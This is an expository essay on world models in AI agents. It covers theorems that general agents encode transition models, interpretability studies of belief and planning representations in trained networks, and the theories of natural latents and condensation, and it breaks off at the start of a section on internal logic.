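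Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment. This result limits the reach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking and reacting.

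The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent must have at least two actions available and always respond to the same goal and history with the same action. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

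The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent knows that the key is in the drawer and can put it back each time it finds it. We offer a choice between two goals:

- Do one particular action first, then search the drawer 20 times and find the key at most k times.
- Do a different action first, then search the drawer 20 times and find the key more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. When k is 0, a competent agent chooses the second goal, and when k is 20, it has to choose the first. In between, it switches near the typical number of successes. An optimal agent would switch at k = 10 if each search finds the key half the time and at k = 19 if each search finds it 95% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the drawer can therefore work out its miss rate from the agent's choices. Repeating the procedure for other actions and states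 recovers the whole transition model.

The bound on the error for a transition with probability p is:

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives almost the same error if it can handle goals of depth 1,001, so even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if its goals are deep enough. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.01 has a possible error of about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. The bound does not apply to agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such agents give no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agents are optimal.

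They also tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent they trained broke the theorem's assumptions, because at every depth it failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the assumptions don't have to be met perfectly for the result to hold, at least in small environments.

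Real agents are rarely competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, then no fixed failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. They therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time, based on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent could then have an accurate model of how drawers work and a wrong model of the weather. The algorithm behind these guarantees needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's model of a known transition is accurate but can't discover an unknown probability. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers the narrower case of a policy that is optimal for a single reward and therefore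 contains only part of the information about its environment.

The assumption that the agent can see the whole state is a more serious limit here, because the key's location is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, if their failure rate is below one half. The extension holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the theorem defines goals in terms of the true state, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After the first action, it does best by moving at random until the required events have happened. It needs to know the transition probabilities to choose the right bet, but it doesn't need to track which state it is in. If the goals referred only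 to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. The extended theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents contain a transition model, but it doesn't show that they keep updating a belief about hidden states, as the agent with the shed key does.

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't specify the model's format. An agent could pass the test with the drawer by memorising which of the two goals to choose for every k. Anyone could work out the miss rate from this list by finding where the answers switch, but no part of the list represents it.

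### Looking for models inside trained networks

Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for a world model more directly. In an early and influential example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict a fact from the first network's activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activity to change a square, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, which is evidence that it used the information.

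The probes had to be fairly complex, which made the format look complicated. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that much simpler probes worked well if they were trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The activity had seemed hard to read only because the earlier probes used the wrong categories. Richens and colleagues raise the related worry that, with probes in general, part of the world model may be in the probe instead of the network.

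The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, so the network had no uncertainty to represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences produced by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, but the symbols don't always reveal the current state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as the agent does after searching the drawer.

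With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can draw it as a point in a triangle. A corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means that all three are equally likely. For Mess3, one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They found a flat two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations that closely matched this fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the slice on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point in the centre.

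The network might instead represent only its predictions for the next symbol, which happen to line up with the beliefs. The two can differ, as in a simpler process that Shai and colleagues describe, which repeats 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that a random digit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next digit, but they should disagree about the one after that. The first observer knows it will be 0, while the second should expect a 1 with probability ¾.

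Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on both. There are 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the true beliefs matched distances in the network's activations with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later digits. The researchers could recover the full pattern only by combining activations from all of the network's layers, so no single layer held the whole belief.

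These networks were trained only on data from hidden Markov models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them designed for the study so that the models were unlikely to have seen them before. The models had to infer each process from the sequence itself. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs did very badly. Targeted edits to this part of the activations left the predictions about as accurate as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

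The main model predicted only about as well as an ideal predictor that could typically see just the last three to five letters. Good predictions alone would not have shown that the model was tracking hidden states, because a predictor with a short memory would have done nearly as well. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more information about the process than the models use in their output. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, so their results show that language models can track beliefs in this way, but not how often they do.

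It is uncertain whether anything similar happens with normal text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success in earlier experiments does not show that transformers do the same with natural language, because those experiments used artificial sequences generated entirely by a hidden Markov model. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for such patterns in large pretrained models. It warns that a triangle in the activations can be misleading, because several internal features that each cover one region can fit together to look like a representation of belief, even though the best single feature already contains all the information useful for prediction.

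### Evidence of planning

The theory involves planning as well as tracking a hidden state. To show that a network plans, researchers need evidence that it represents future actions and that these representations influence what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of both in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

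Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. With these probes, they could read whole routes from the agent's activity before it moved. Over several rounds of internal computation, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent dropped routes that didn't work. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the agent usually followed it. Together, these results are strong evidence of planning, because they show both what the plan contains and that it affects what the agent does. The plan's square-by-square format suits a puzzle on a grid, but it might be useless for a task that isn't on one, such as planning a party.

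In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe a simpler kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

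The model evidently chose an ending in advance and wrote towards it, but the experiment does not show that it predicted the consequences of different endings and compared their value. A mechanism that proposes rhymes and another that writes towards a chosen word could produce the same result without a general model of the world. The Sokoban agent fits the theory better because it considers and rejects alternatives, although the experiments do not show that it calculates expected utilities.

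### Does a world model have a readable structure?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about agent foundations, argues in the essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that if minds contain world models, these models should have a common format. A planner might need any fact in the model, since it is often impossible to tell in advance which facts will matter, and the agent's habits and rules of thumb also respond to what the model contains. All of these parts can work together only if the model stores its concepts in a consistent and stable way. The inner workings of a particular habit can be messy, because other parts of the agent only need its result. Someone who worked out the model's format could therefore read all of it at once, but would have to decipher habits one by one.

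Ruthenis also expects an advanced agent to have one model rather than many separate ones. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep two unrelated models if it never did both at once. But if it argues with its opponent during a match, the argument may distract the opponent from the game, and losing may change the opponent's mood, so the AI has to connect what it knows about the two activities. Ruthenis supports this with neuroscientific evidence that conscious moments are those in which the brain combines information from different regions. But this evidence shows only that brains sometimes share information widely, and regions that use different formats could do that by translating between them.

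The essay itself gives some evidence against a single world model in current systems. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its output about the tower then treated it as being in Rome, but its output about Rome didn't mention the tower. Editing a fact about cheese also didn't change the output about particular kinds of cheese. We would expect such changes to spread in a unified world model. Ruthenis thinks the most likely explanations are that researchers haven't yet found the unified model or that AI systems will develop one only when they become more capable. Either could be true, but both make his claim difficult to test on existing systems.

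According to Ruthenis, a world model includes both a store of concepts and a process that uses them to simulate particular situations. The simulation can be selective. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and certain groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Someone can predict a glider's path by drawing a line while the space ahead is empty, and needs to think about individual cells only when the glider approaches something. Simulating selectively would take less calculation than planning exactly. Ruthenis is more confident that the store of concepts would be readable than that the simulations would be, because a simulation may also draw on habits and the senses.

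A later essay, *Research Agenda*, proposes building a readable world model with no agent attached. It starts from the premise that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts and using their understanding of the parts to understand the whole. Human world models must therefore let people reason in steps small enough for their limited working memory. Ruthenis infers that the world has a structure that permits this and that a good enough compression program would find it. The program would look for the shortest description of a large dataset, written in a language that people can read, such as Python. If it needed new concepts, the shortest way to define them would usually be a series of small steps from familiar ones. A neural network would be a long definition, because the description would have to list every parameter.

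This is close to DreamCoder's method of shortening a library and the programs written with it, but on a vastly larger scale. Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

- finding the concept that summarises a given set of measurements
- recognising a known concept when it appears in different data
- sorting raw data into sets from which the program can learn concepts

The first two problems depend on each other. The program needs many examples of a concept to learn it, but can't recognise those examples until it has learned the concept. Solving the third problem is meant to break this circle, but Ruthenis says he has no solid solution to it.

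A researcher who commented on the essay objected that the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs from examples. Ruthenis replied that he would use different theoretical tools, but the essay doesn't yet describe a working algorithm. Another reader questioned whether a useful world model has to consist of symbols. The sentence "I put the large box inside of the smaller box" is grammatical, but people see at once that it describes something impossible, apparently without proving it from the boxes' volumes. Ruthenis accepted that a model might be readable enough if some system could translate it into symbols. This is a significant concession for a theory of format, because almost any format could meet that condition with a good enough translator.

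A critic of the earlier essay made a different objection, that one model can divide the same world in several ways, for example by sorting people by profession or ethnicity. The divisions an AI learns, and therefore its concepts, may depend on its training.

The idea of a world model leaves open how the model is stored, as the shed key example shows. The agent could store a table with a probability for each combination of the key's location, the condition of the drawer and the result of a search. Each has two possibilities, so the table has eight entries. The agent could instead store four numbers: the probability that the key is in the drawer, the probability that the drawer is cluttered, and the two miss rates. It would also need a rule that searching the drawer never finds a key that is in the coat. Both versions give the same predictions and recommend the same searches. But if the agent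 learns that the key is less likely to be in the drawer than it had thought, it has to change six entries in the table and only one number in the second version, because only the second version has a separate constituent for where the key is.

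## How a world model divides into concepts

Two agents can make the same predictions about the shed key and still divide the problem into different variables. Suppose Alice's model has one variable for where the key is and another for whether the drawer is cluttered. Bob's model also has a variable for clutter, but instead of the key's location it has a variable called "match". Match is true if the drawer is cluttered and the key is in it, or if the drawer is tidy and the key is in the coat. Bob needs both match and clutter to work out where the key is, but with the right probabilities he predicts exactly what Alice predicts. He also needs two probabilities for match (0.9 if the drawer is cluttered and 0.1 if it is tidy), while Alice needs only one for the location.

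"Location" seems like a sensible concept and "match" seems like an artificial one, but the agents' predictions give no reason to prefer either. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) associates this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that theories can agree on everything testable and still have completely different internal structures. In practice, though, minds often seem to arrive at the same concepts. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Two recent theories, natural latents and condensation, describe conditions under which different models of the same world must share latent variables.

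### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that an agent uses to explain how they are related. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part is enough to work out Λ.

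Their standard example is a gas in a sealed container. Two well-separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, which can be found by precisely measuring either one. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other. The temperature is therefore at least approximately a natural latent.

The key's location also qualifies if X₁ is everything in the drawer and X₂ is everything in the coat. The key is in one place exactly when it is missing from the other, so a complete view of either place reveals where it is. If the other contents are unrelated, the location explains everything the two places have in common. Bob's match variable fails the redundancy condition because nobody can tell from the coat whether the drawer is cluttered.

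Exact natural latents are rare. Two variables have one only if each variable alone determines some fact with certainty and the two are independent given that fact. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors, which they measure with entropy. The entropy H(Λ) is the average number of bits needed to record Λ, and H(Λ | X₁) is the average number still needed when X₁ is already known. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both small.

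For example, before any search, the agent's uncertainty about the key's location is 0.47 bits. One search of the tidy drawer reduces it to an average of 0.13 bits, but one search of the cluttered drawer reduces it only to 0.38. A single search of a cluttered drawer gives the agent much less information than a complete view of its contents would.

Whether a latent is natural also depends on how we divide up the observations. The bias of a die is close to a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, because either set reveals a lot about the bias. It is far from one between two single rolls, since one roll reveals little. An earlier draft by Wentworth and Lorell had a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that we could drop any one observation without losing information about the latent. The current condition is stricter with more than two observations, because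 each one has to reveal the latent by itself.

### Why natural latents can be translated

The main result depends on a theorem about two latents. Suppose one latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and the other is redundant, meaning it can be calculated from X₁ alone, as f₁(X₁), or from X₂ alone, as f₂(X₂). Then the mediator determines the redundant latent. For any fixed value of the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both equal the redundant latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of the mediator allows only one value of the redundant latent.

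Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has latents that mediate between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem Bob's latents determine it. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model to conclude this. In the shed case, Bob's match and clutter variables together mediate between the drawer and the coat, so they determine Alice's location variable.

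Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. A latent that Alice can translate into every model Bob might have must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

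Alice's concept is guaranteed to have a translation into Bob's model, but Bob may have concepts that Alice lacks. For example, she lacks the concept "match" if her model consists only of the location. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Given the second batch of flips, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the result of the first, almost all of it from coins very close to fair. The error in the theorem's conclusion is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is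 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines which side came up more often in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

These results show when a translation must exist, but they don't show that minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts would benefit from using it. It is also the largest variable that either observation alone reveals, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but a particular mind may not have these limits.

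### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he introduced in 2025, begins with how a mind retrieves what it knows. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a collection of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk hears all of a visitor's questions and then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

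Compressing everything into one notebook would make the collection as short as possible, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer any question. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a visitor who asked about both would receive the same mathematics twice. It is better to put the equations in their own notebook, with both tags. The shared notebook resembles the shared routines in DreamCoder's library, except that DreamCoder minimises the length of the whole collection and the clerk minimises how much is fetched for each visit.

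In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The tags become a contribution relation, which specifies the givens each latent helps reconstruct. The latents that contribute to a given must together be enough to recover it exactly. A latent that contributes to every given is at the top, and one that contributes to a single given is at the bottom.

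There are two ways to score an answer to a set of questions. The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any of the givens in question. But the clerk always fetches the notebook on differential equations along with the one on fluid mechanics, so the fluid mechanics notebook needn't repeat what is in the other. The conditioned score therefore counts only the entropy that each latent has left once we know the latents above it, meaning those that contribute to all the same givens and at least one more.

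Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the relevant givens, which is the least information needed to answer the questions. If the conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example of a perfect condensation. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If we store each word separately, each takes 2 bits, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. The joint entropy of two words is only 3 bits, because they share a topic. If we instead store the topic once, tagged for all three words, and use 1 bit for each choice of word, answering any question requires reading exactly as many bits as the joint entropy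 of the words it concerns.

The tags matter as much as the latents. If the topic has tags for only the second and third words, the first word has to include the topic too. A question about the first two words then takes 4 bits again, even though the collection still contains a variable for the topic.

### A coin with an unknown bias

The topic was easy to store perfectly because any word reveals it. A coin's bias is harder to store perfectly. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 10% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the givens are its flips. The natural choice is a top latent for the bias and a bottom latent for each flip.

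It takes 1 bit to record which kind of coin it is. If we know the bias, recording each flip takes another 0.47 bits on average, so a question about two flips has a conditioned score of 1 + 2 × 0.47 = 1.94 bits. The simple score is 3 bits, because each flip takes a full bit to record without knowing the bias. We can lower the simple score to 1.94 bits too if we replace each flip with a record of whether the coin landed on its less likely side. The chance of that is 10% whichever way the coin is biased, so knowing the bias no longer shortens the record.

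The joint entropy of the two flips is 1.68 bits. The difference of 0.26 bits is the uncertainty about the bias that would remain, on average, after seeing both flips. Two heads or two tails, which happen 82% of the time, make us almost 99% sure of the bias. One head and one tail leave our uncertainty about the bias unchanged. The clerk has fetched a complete record of the bias, but the flips provide only part of that information.

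| Flips in the question | Bias plus flips | Joint entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.27 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 5.69 | 0.003 |

Storing the flips without a variable for the bias takes 1 bit per flip. Compared with that, including the variable increases the number of bits needed for a question about one flip, slightly reduces it for two, and greatly reduces it for ten. A perfect condensation has to do well on every question, so the one with the bias variable is not perfect however many times we flip the coin. We can nearly fix this by making each given variable a batch of ten flips, since even a question about one batch then has a gap of only 0.003 bits. The bias is also nearly a natural latent between two such batches.

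Demski also describes an algorithmic version of the theory in which the notebooks contain actual strings of 0s and 1s. The latent for the bias doesn't help in that version if the givens are single flips, because writing down a flip takes at least one whole symbol. In a later essay, *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski suggests allowing symbols of different lengths, with shorter ones for more likely events. Three equally likely kinds of weather could then each have a symbol of about 1.58 bits, instead of a code that mixes several days together. Demski has not worked out how to rebuild the whole theory on this basis.

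### When two condensations correspond

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same givens correspond. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that the correspondence holds for each latent taken together with all those above it, not for single latents. This combined information in one condensation determines the combined information at the same place in the other, and vice versa. In Kirchner's example, one agent might store whether the second word belongs to the pair "cat" and "hammer", and another whether it belongs to the pair "cat" and "saw". Neither answer reveals anything about the other without the topic, but given the topic, each determines the other.

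Perfect condensation requires every latent to be recoverable from any single given that it contributes to. The latents must also form a hierarchy in which each one depends directly only on those above it. Many ordinary situations don't allow this. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the lamp is on when they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but they are independent of each other, so a shared latent would have nothing to contain. We therefore have to store all three facts separately, which takes 3 bits, though their joint entropy is only 2. They have no natural latent either. People understand such lamps easily, presumably because they know a rule that connects the three facts, which shared variables alone can't replace.

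Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations. In these, information may have leaked from one latent into its neighbours, so the theorem lets us recover a latent from a somewhat larger group of latents in the other condensation. The error depends on how far the other condensation is from a proper hierarchy.

Gillen and Chiang show how the scores distinguish good models from bad ones, using 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of similar shape, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on some questions but very badly on most. A model that generates all the points from one block of random numbers scores well only when the question is about all 36. A model with separate variables for the groups, the cluster centres and the shared shape scores much better on most questions, though not perfectly, because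 a few points can't determine these variables exactly.

In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a condition for less tidy cases, which he calls almost perfect condensation. There can't be too many latents, they must approximately form a hierarchy, and each one must be recoverable from any large enough part of the givens it contributes to, together with the latents above it. One example involves many biased dice. Each given is the sum of rolls from two different dice, and every die contributes to many sums. A die's bias can be recovered from a large enough collection of these sums, but not from a single one.

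The latents of two such condensations should match one to one if both condensations are well separated, meaning that within each, the latents that contribute to several givens contribute to substantially different sets of givens. Otherwise, each latent in one condensation is still determined by a small group of latents in the other.

Eisenstat's example of the weaker correspondence is a random walk, where someone takes a step forward or back at each moment. One agent may divide the walk in half, divide each half again, and so on, recording the position at every cut. Another may cut at slightly different times. Their variables won't match one to one, but a few of one agent's positions will usually give a good estimate of any one of the other's. Similarly, in a picture of a tree whose branches are nearly as large as the tree, it is hard to separate information about the tree's overall shape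 from information about its branches.

### What each theory guarantees

The theories of natural latents and condensation agree in the simplest case. Gillen and Chiang proved that any approximate natural latent becomes an approximate condensation, with the latent at the top and each given stored separately below it. They also constructed a natural latent from a condensation by collecting all the latents that contribute to more than one given. In general, the result meets only a weaker redundancy condition, which requires that it can be recovered when any one of the givens is left out. It meets the usual condition if nearly all the information shared among the givens is common to all of them.

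Condensation describes more of a world model's structure than natural latents do. A natural latent is a single variable, so one for a whole photograph would combine everything the photograph's parts have in common. Condensation can separate the light in the whole scene from the colour of one wall, and can also represent details that appear only once. But natural latents guarantee translation under weaker conditions. Alice can translate her natural latent into Bob's model even if he has organised it badly, as long as his latents mediate, whereas condensations correspond only if both agents have condensed well.

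According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks the theory of natural latents suggests too strongly that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to look for what different agents can have in common. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, because it also gives conditions under which only one set of latents is correct, apart from how they are labelled.

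Experiments have only begun to test whether trained networks organise information in this way. Kirchner used the conditioned score to compare methods of extracting concepts from small language models. A sparse autoencoder, which finds many features, only a few of which are active at once, did best on openings of children's stories. Its most informative feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. It had divided the 50 words into broad groups, while the autoencoder had used its few yes-or-no features to detect particular words. These comparisons show that the score depends on the shape of a concept. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

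### Symbols and local relevance

Condensed information has what Demski calls local relevance, meaning that a typical question can be answered from a small part of it. Demski suggests that this is often what people mean when they call a representation symbolic. For example, the minus sign alone shows that a number is negative, and the date of birth on an identity card is enough to work out someone's age. By contrast, judging the mood at a party requires combining many small cues, and judging the quality of a painting requires looking at the whole canvas.

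On this account, whether a representation is symbolic depends on the questions it is used to answer. Marr's numerals illustrate this. The last digit of an Arabic numeral is enough to tell whether the number is even, but checking whether it is divisible by seven requires all the digits. Being symbolic is therefore a matter of degree, and maps and networks of variables can be symbolic for some purposes.

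Local relevance can explain why a mind would have separate concepts, but Demski acknowledges that it doesn't yet explain grammar-like phenomena, such as the way concepts combine. A mind would need the same notebooks, on dogs, cats and chasing, to think that the dog chased the cat or that the cat chased the dog. A contribution relation that only determines which notebooks to fetch doesn't specify which animal did the chasing. The mind also needs rules for combining concepts into structured thoughts.

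### Objections

Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of cognition, because it scores a notebook only on how much a reader must retrieve from it. A short notebook that takes a year to decipher scores better than a longer one that is easy to read. The assumption that visitors ask several questions together also seems artificial. "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as one question, but if every combination did, the best-scoring method would be to store a separate answer for each, and no shared concepts would appear. Demski suggests also penalizing storage, since separate answers to every combination would take up enormous space. This seems more realistic for a mind with limited memory, though it is uncertain whether the theorems would still hold.

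The approximate theorem for natural latents allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If their predictions differ, their concepts can be completely different even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart their predictions are, is fairly small. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain a million random binary digits. Alice is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, but she allows a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) that they are unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but he allows the same chance that they are copies. Because each gives some weight to the other's hypothesis, the divergence is at most 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole string of a million digits, while Bob's is empty, since he thinks the envelopes have almost nothing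 in common.

Alice and Bob would soon agree if they looked at the digits. After 60 matching digits, Bob should think a copy about a thousand times more likely than a coincidence. Agents with plenty of shared experience may therefore avoid the problem in practice. But the problem remains for matters on which they have little evidence, where translation is most likely to be difficult.

Another objection is that both theories fail to distinguish individual objects from kinds. Whether a hundred photographs show one Dalmatian or different Dalmatians, a latent for their common features could satisfy mediation and redundancy. But if one dog loses an ear, people expect the ear to be missing from later photographs of that dog, not from photographs of other Dalmatians. Condensation captures some of the difference between a dog and its breed, because the latent for the dog contributes to only some of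 the photographs that the latent for the breed contributes to. However, the latents for a breed and for dogs in general are nested in the same way, so nesting alone can't distinguish an individual from a narrow kind. A fuller model would need to include the order of the photographs and what happens when someone intervenes on one dog. Both theories could take this information as input, but neither theory's definitions require it.

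There may also be no single formula for good concepts. Eisenstat admits that his definition of almost perfect condensation involves many somewhat arbitrary choices. He also considers a version for spatial data. Many measurements from one corner of a region reveal less about its shape than the same number spread across it, so he replaces the number of measurements with a test of how well they cover the region. Each kind of data might need its own version of this test. Eisenstat also notes that the new conditions have no clear connection to the original scores. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* attempts to connect them.

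Anyone who thinks that no finite theory can describe thinking will expect such revisions to continue forever. But even without a universal formula, the theorems can guarantee that two agents share certain concepts wherever the theorems' conditions hold, just as a theorem about right-angled triangles is useful even though most triangles are not right-angled. Their usefulness depends on how many ordinary concepts meet the conditions, and so far the clearest examples are artificial ones such as coins, dice and clusters of points.

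### A small number of data structures

One conjecture is that a few types of data structure are enough to represent both the world and the meanings of words, without one formula that picks out every good concept. A mind could have a tree for parts within parts, a table for the properties of many individuals, a map for positions, and a sequence for events over time. The word "branch" would refer to a place in a tree of parts, "red" to an entry in a table, "beside" to a relation on a map, and "melt" to a kind of change in a sequence. An individual would be a row in a table and a kind would be a pattern across many rows, so objects and kinds would no longer look alike.

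The conjecture fits with how quickly children learn words. A child who hears "branch" while looking at a tree has fewer meanings to consider if words can refer only to certain places in a few types of structure. The conjecture also fits Eisenstat's examples, which differ in type. The random walk divides into a tree of intervals. He also mentions experiments that measure many properties of many subjects, and these measurements form a table. But fast learning is weak evidence for a short list of types, because a child with a long list and good guesses about which type is relevant could learn just as quickly.

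The conjecture is also easy to satisfy if the types are too flexible. A large enough table can store any finite set of facts, including the facts in a tree or a map. To make a claim about format, the conjecture has to limit which operations each type makes easy. A tree, for example, makes it easy to move a whole branch in one step. We could then look for words whose ordinary use requires operations that none of the types make easy, and finding many would count against the conjecture.

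## Thought as inference in an internal logic

A mind that has the concepts *dog*, *cat* and *chase* still needs a way to think that the dog chased the cat and not the reverse. A logic provides one. Some of its rules combine symbols into formulas, and others derive new formulas from old ones by responding only to how the old ones are built. As a theory of thought, an internal logic is the claim that a mind contains such formulas and follows such rules. (Category theorists use "internal logic" in another sense, for a language in which they can reason about the objects of a category as if they were sets.)

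### Deriving where the key is

The simplest symbols are names, such as "key" and "drawer". A predicate stands for a property or relation and combines with names to make a formula that is true or false. In(key, drawer) means the key is in the drawer, and In(drawer, key) means the reverse. The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if" build longer formulas from shorter ones. A variable, such as x, marks a place that any name can fill, and a quantifier, such as "for every x" or "for some x", specifies how many things the formula is true of.

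An inference rule permits a step from formulas of one shape to a formula of another. The shed key requires three:

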